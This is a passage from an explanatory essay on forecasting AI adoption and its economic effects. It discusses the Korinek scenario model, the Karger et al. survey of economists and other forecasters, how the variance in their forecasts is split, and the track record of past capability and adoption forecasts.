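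*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that the approach gives systematically low answers, though its author is only 75% confident that the post is largely correct. Its main explanation is that forecasters underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong about the first three stages should also trust their view of the fourth less. People plausibly adjust too little, but showing a systematic bias would require a large set of such forecasts with known outcomes, because Trump's nomination is only one case and events with a 2% probability sometimes happen.

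A long list of alternative routes can make success look too likely, just as a long list of required steps can make it look too unlikely. If a robot could become common through any one of five independent routes, such as hotels, hospitals, care homes, rental or remote operation, and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 41%.

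It helps to keep the number of steps in an adoption forecast small and to check whether each is necessary. Full capability may not be necessary, for instance, because household robots could spread before they can work alone if customers are happy with a robot that a remote worker steers half the time. It also helps to estimate the probability of the final event directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 40% and the product is 5%, one of them must be wrong, and the forecaster can look for the step that explains the gap.

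### Where adoption enters an economic model

For many decisions, the effect on jobs and output matters more than the date of a milestone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates these effects up to 2030 from assumptions about capability and adoption. The Anthropic Institute, which has ties to a company that sells AI, published the paper in September 2026.

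Adoption is one of the model's inputs. The first input, m, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. The second, d, is the "diffusion share", the fraction of those tasks' individual performances that people or firms actually carry out with AI. (If companies use AI for four out of ten contract reviews, d is 40% for that task.) The third, a, is the logarithm of the productivity gain each time. With labour earning 60% of all income, the gain in overall productivity is roughly

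0.6 × m × d × a.

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that, mainly because firms also invest in more equipment and computing.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
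| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

"Cognitive" employment means management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up 62% of American employment.

Because m and d always appear as a product, wide use of limited AI can have the same effect as limited use of very capable AI. If capability reaches the extreme scenario's 50% but adoption reaches only the modest scenario's 20%, AI does 10% of all tasks, which is less than in the middle scenario. A forecaster who correctly predicted an extraordinary advance in capability could therefore still greatly overestimate its effect by 2030.

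Employment also depends on whether AI does the task alone or helps a worker. To a first approximation, this makes no difference to overall productivity, but it matters a great deal to the person who used to do the task. The model also needs an assumption about how easily workers who lose their jobs can find work in other occupations, so even a perfect adoption forecast isn't enough to predict unemployment.

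The starting values for mid-2026 are m = 14% and d = 10%. Korinek and colleagues base d on the Census Bureau's survey of firms, but set it below the 18% measured in late 2025 because firms use AI for only part of their work. They take the starting value of m from Anthropic's data on Claude use at work and consider it conservative. For 2030, however, they chose m with reference to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. So m changes from a measure of use to a measure of capability, and part of its rise from 14% to as much as 50% may be adoption that d is supposed to cover.

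Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say they aren't predictions. As in McKinsey's model, the inputs move together. The extreme scenario combines the most capable AI with the fastest adoption, the largest gains, the most replacement and the hardest job search. A forecaster who thinks a sudden advance in capability would lead to strict rules would need to try other combinations, which the researchers' online tool allows.

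Members of the public do expect a different combination. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and asked about capability and use separately. The median answers imply an m of 44%, not far below the extreme scenario, but a d of only 40%, the same as in the middle scenario. Running each person's answers through the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the middle scenario. People can therefore expect both very capable AI and moderate economic effects without contradicting themselves.

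Data from the next year will hardly help to choose between the scenarios, because they all start from the same values in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The small effects on employment so far fit both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one.

The model doesn't allow for rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops in 2030. In the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI, because demand for electricians and builders grows while no machine competes with them. If capable robots arrived in those years, these workers could lose some or all of that gain.

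## What forecasters say when capability and effects are asked separately

Economists, like the American public, expect AI to become very capable but to have moderate economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked forecasters how capable AI will be in 2030, and then what would happen to growth and employment at each level of capability.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the experts they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region.

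### Three levels of capability in 2030

Respondents divided their probability between three scenarios, each of which covers both software and machines.

| Progress by 2030 | Software | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
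| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, and regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios therefore already include the time until the machine is worth its price, as does high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys. The need for legal permission, acceptance, reorganisation and enough robots could still delay use.

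| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' forecasts barely differ, but people within each group disagree. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

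### What economists expect to follow

The next table gives the economists' median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| | Overall forecast | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
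| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Work hours with generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Work hours with generative AI, 2050 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% |

It may seem odd that economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61% and still forecast growth of 2.5%, when the average for the previous five years was 2.4%. But their answers fit together. Weighting the growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by the probabilities of the scenarios gives

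0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5.

This is only a rough check, because it mixes average probabilities with median forecasts. Greater confidence in rapid AI progress would not change the result much. An economist who was certain of it and otherwise agreed with these medians would forecast 3.3%.

Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues list for the same years are about 2%, so even 2.5% is a relatively high forecast. With one extra percentage point of growth a year, the American economy in the rapid scenario would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast.

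The other groups expect more growth from rapid progress. Their median forecasts for 2045–2049 were 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. No group's median came near the 30% a year that some models of advanced AI produce. But respondents were unsure how rapid progress would affect the economy. The median economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. The economists' pooled answers also imply about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45%.

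Karger and colleagues estimate how many people AI would push out of the labour force by comparing participation in 2050 under slow and rapid progress. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so most of these people would have stopped looking for work. The calculation assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario, although AI assists a quarter of work hours there.

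People with similar forecasts can support very different policies. The public's forecasts are close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 71.8% of them supported.

### From capability to use, and from use to growth

The question about work hours measures adoption. Under rapid progress, economists' median forecasts are that generative AI will assist 24.2% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. A straight line between these points reaches half of work hours in about 2044, as does an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. This implies an adoption lag of 13 or 14 years after the end of 2030, when AI has the capabilities described in the rapid scenario. Scott Alexander's median lag was ten years for a harder target, AI that does half of knowledge-work jobs.

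Slow adoption explains only part of the modest growth forecasts. Economists expect AI to assist two and a half times as many work hours in 2050 under rapid progress as under slow progress, but they expect growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher. So they also seem to think that an hour of work with AI won't produce dramatically more than an hour without it, or that something else will hold growth back.

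Work hours are an imperfect measure of adoption because they exclude work that machines do without people. If AI progresses rapidly, superforecasters expect it to assist only 33% of work hours in 2050, compared with 62% among economists and 60% among AI experts. But they expect AI to use 19.5% of US electricity, more than the economists' 15%. These forecasts could be consistent if superforecasters expect AI to work mostly alone.

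### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points a year. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

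Tom Cunningham, an economist who works on AI, concluded that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast capabilities will advance, and much less about how quickly AI will spread or how well it will replace human work. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the people they surveyed.

His list contains evidence for both sides. Three of the lowest forecasts, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the International Monetary Fund, assume that firms will profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks. The first two took that figure from Svanberg and colleagues' study of custom-built computer vision. This assumption about cost is shaky for language models, but it can't account for most of the gap. If firms automated every exposed task, Acemoglu's estimate would rise from 0.07 to only about 0.3 percentage points a year. It would stay low mainly because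 he counts only 20% of tasks as exposed, which is an assumption about capability.

Other entries on the list differ more about economics. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, and that this would add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The two assume similar shares of work and get very different growth. (In GATE, AI also keeps improving and investors pour more than a tenth of world output into computing, so capability still explains some of the difference.)

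### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues measure the two kinds of disagreement among their respondents using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They imagine drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from the range the forecaster gave for that scenario. The total variance of the outcome has four parts, shown here for economists.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
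|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The second and fourth rows show the disagreement between economists. For growth in 2025–2029 they are 16.1% and 0.3%, so by this measure about 98% of the disagreement is about effects. The other groups, including the AI experts, show the same pattern. The first row is by far the largest, so most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them.

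The method has a feature that favours this result. By the formula that Karger and colleagues derive, the last row equals

variance of the forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress × (average outcome if rapid − average outcome otherwise)².

Disagreement about capability therefore adds little to disagreement about growth when forecasters on average expect capability to have little effect on growth. The published figures imply that economists on average expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in 2025–2029. If they had expected it to add about seven, with everything else unchanged, disagreement about capability would have contributed as much as disagreement about its effects.

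An invented example in the paper shows how the result can reverse. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. In this example, disagreement about capability makes up 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects only 3%. Cunningham's view may fit people who expect enormous effects, but the survey contained few of them. Karger and colleagues also cap the growth forecasts at 10% when pooling them, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate. This further reduces the influence of people who expect enormous effects.

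A second problem is that the calculation merges slow and moderate progress, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Economists disagree most about slow versus moderate progress, and the calculation treats that disagreement as being about effects. The spread of their probabilities for slow progress suggests a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, and the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points. As a rough estimate, the misplaced variance is therefore (0.32 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.037, out of a total of 1.494² ≈ 2.23, or 1.7%. Moving it to the capability side leaves about 14% for effects and 2% for capability. Effects still account for more of the variance than capability, but by about seven to one instead of more than fifty to one.

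### Neither 2030 nor 2050 is a clean test

The question dates cause more trouble. The scenarios describe capability at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth question covers 2025–2029, and the earlier participation question asks about the beginning of 2030. The most impressive capabilities in the rapid scenario could therefore arrive after the dates these questions cover. Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy could reasonably give similar growth forecasts for 2025–2029 under all three scenarios.

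The questions about 2050 have the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI in the twenty years after 2030. Of two economists who both assume slow progress until 2030, one may expect a breakthrough in 2035 and the other none. If the first forecasts much lower participation for 2050, the method counts this as a disagreement about effects, though the two may agree about how a given machine would affect employment.

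The results suggest this happens. Within a scenario, the economists' disagreement about participation has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for 2030 and 4.2 points for 2050. Some of that increase must come from disagreement about wages, retirement or policy, but the survey can't separate that part from disagreement about later AI progress.

The scenarios combine software with robots, which creates a similar ambiguity. If one economist's forecast accounts for the robots in the rapid scenario and another's considers only software, the method again counts the difference as a disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. But if they did, some of the forecasts for rapid progress leave out the capable robots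 that the scenario describes.

The forecasts for different kinds of work suggest that the groups imagined different machines. If progress is rapid, economists expect skilled trades and industrial workers to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar work stays at about 20%. AI experts expect white-collar work to fall to 18%, and superforecasters expect it to fall to 16%.

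Respondents may not have taken the rapid scenario literally. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he seriously asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks this might happen and that things would then "go bananas". If a specialist took two years to ask that question seriously, people answering an eight-hour questionnaire may have stayed close to what they know. The survey also displayed past data prominently next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues accept may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

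Their conclusion therefore seems right in a limited form. The economists they surveyed disagree more about effects in a given scenario than about the scenarios' probabilities, but the figures for 2050 overstate how much of this disagreement is about economics. A survey could settle the matter by asking for forecasts of growth in 2035–2039, assuming that AI reaches a stated level in 2030 and then stops improving. It should also ask about software and robots separately.

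### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, provides a partial check. In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of the same questions. The table shows LEAP's medians.

| | Probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Overall growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Growth if rapid, 2045–2049 | Participation if rapid, 2050 |
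|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 25%, 50%, 20% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 20%, 55%, 23% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer scientists | 25%, 51%, 15% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 50.0% |
| Superforecasters | 26%, 54%, 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 55.8% |
| Public | 28%, 49%, 20% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 60.0% |

LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and gave slow progress 25%, compared with 40%. Yet both groups forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. Karger and colleagues report that the two samples differ in their beliefs about capability but hardly differ in their beliefs about economic outcomes.

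This supports their view less than it seems to. At the main survey's medians, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in rounded answers. For 2045–2049, when capability has had more time to affect growth, LEAP's economists did forecast more growth, 3.0% compared with 2.5%. The higher probabilities may reflect AI progress over the winter, after most of the main survey had taken place, or the fact that different people were asked.

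The February questions covered capability and economic outcomes but not work hours, so they don't measure use, the step between the two. Robotaxis appear only as a capability, in the moderate scenario. Someone who gives that scenario a 50% probability isn't forecasting what share of journeys robotaxis will provide.

### Reasons for delay

Respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to find and count recurring reasons, and checked part of its work by hand. To explain why highly capable AI would add only modestly to growth, economists most often wrote that its use would spread slowly and unevenly. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

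Some respondents named specific physical constraints. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first," and expected regulation to slow things further. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, adds that data centres, chips and robot factories also take years to build. This reason fits the rapid scenario well, because robots can be cheap and reliable before there are enough of them to have much effect.

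Other reasons are harder to reconcile with the instructions. One respondent mentioned "brittle deployment in complex domains" as a risk under rapid progress, although the scenario assumes AI as reliable as people. The respondent may have meant that a system can be reliable at its task and still fail when a company connects it to the rest of its operations, or may have assumed a weaker AI than the scenario describes.

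Several economists pointed to a delay between AI adoption and measured productivity gains. When a firm adopts AI, it spends time and money on training staff and reorganizing its work. National accounts don't include the result as an asset, so costs rise first and measured productivity improves only later. AI could therefore already be in wide use while the growth figures look unchanged.

Many of the reasons, such as an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change, would reduce growth however fast companies adopted AI. A growth forecast of 2.5% therefore combines a judgement about AI with judgements about everything else, so it isn't an adoption forecast. Comparing scenarios gives cleaner evidence because most of those other forces stay the same.

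Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates, while AI policy professionals worried more than others about an investment bubble. AI industry professionals and superforecasters mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all the obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if that happened.

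### The record so far

None of the survey's forecast dates has arrived yet. The older forecasts whose dates have passed, or whose events came early, give mixed evidence.

| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: two-legged robots can beat the fastest runners over 5 km by early 2028 | Capability | About two years early |
| AI researchers, 2016: robots can fold laundry like a shop employee by early 2022 | Capability | Nobody has shown it, almost five years later |
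| Lyft's president, 2016: self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides by 2021 | Adoption | Far from true even in 2026 |
| American firms, winter 2025–26: 22% of firms use AI six months later | Adoption | Just under 22% |

The capability forecasts missed in both directions. The adoption forecasts differ mainly in their time horizon, which was six months for the firms and five years for Lyft's president. Adoption forecasts can also be too low, as UBS's forecast for humanoid robots in 2026 seems to have been.

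Four or five cases can't show whether people forecast capability or adoption better. Suppose forecasters give ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, and their ranges do so for capability but contain it only 60% of the time for adoption. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 80 resolved questions of each kind. It would take more if the questions all depended on the same trend in AI, because one surprise could make many forecasts wrong at once.

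A fair comparison would also need the same people to forecast both kinds of event, for the same technology and over the same number of years. Karger and colleagues have collected such paired forecasts, of the scenarios and of work hours, and the first pairs will resolve around 2030. The work-hour forecasts will be easier to score because surveys can measure work hours, while a panel of experts will have to judge which scenario fits best. If software has reached the rapid level by then and household robots are still at the slow one, the panel may not agree on an answer.
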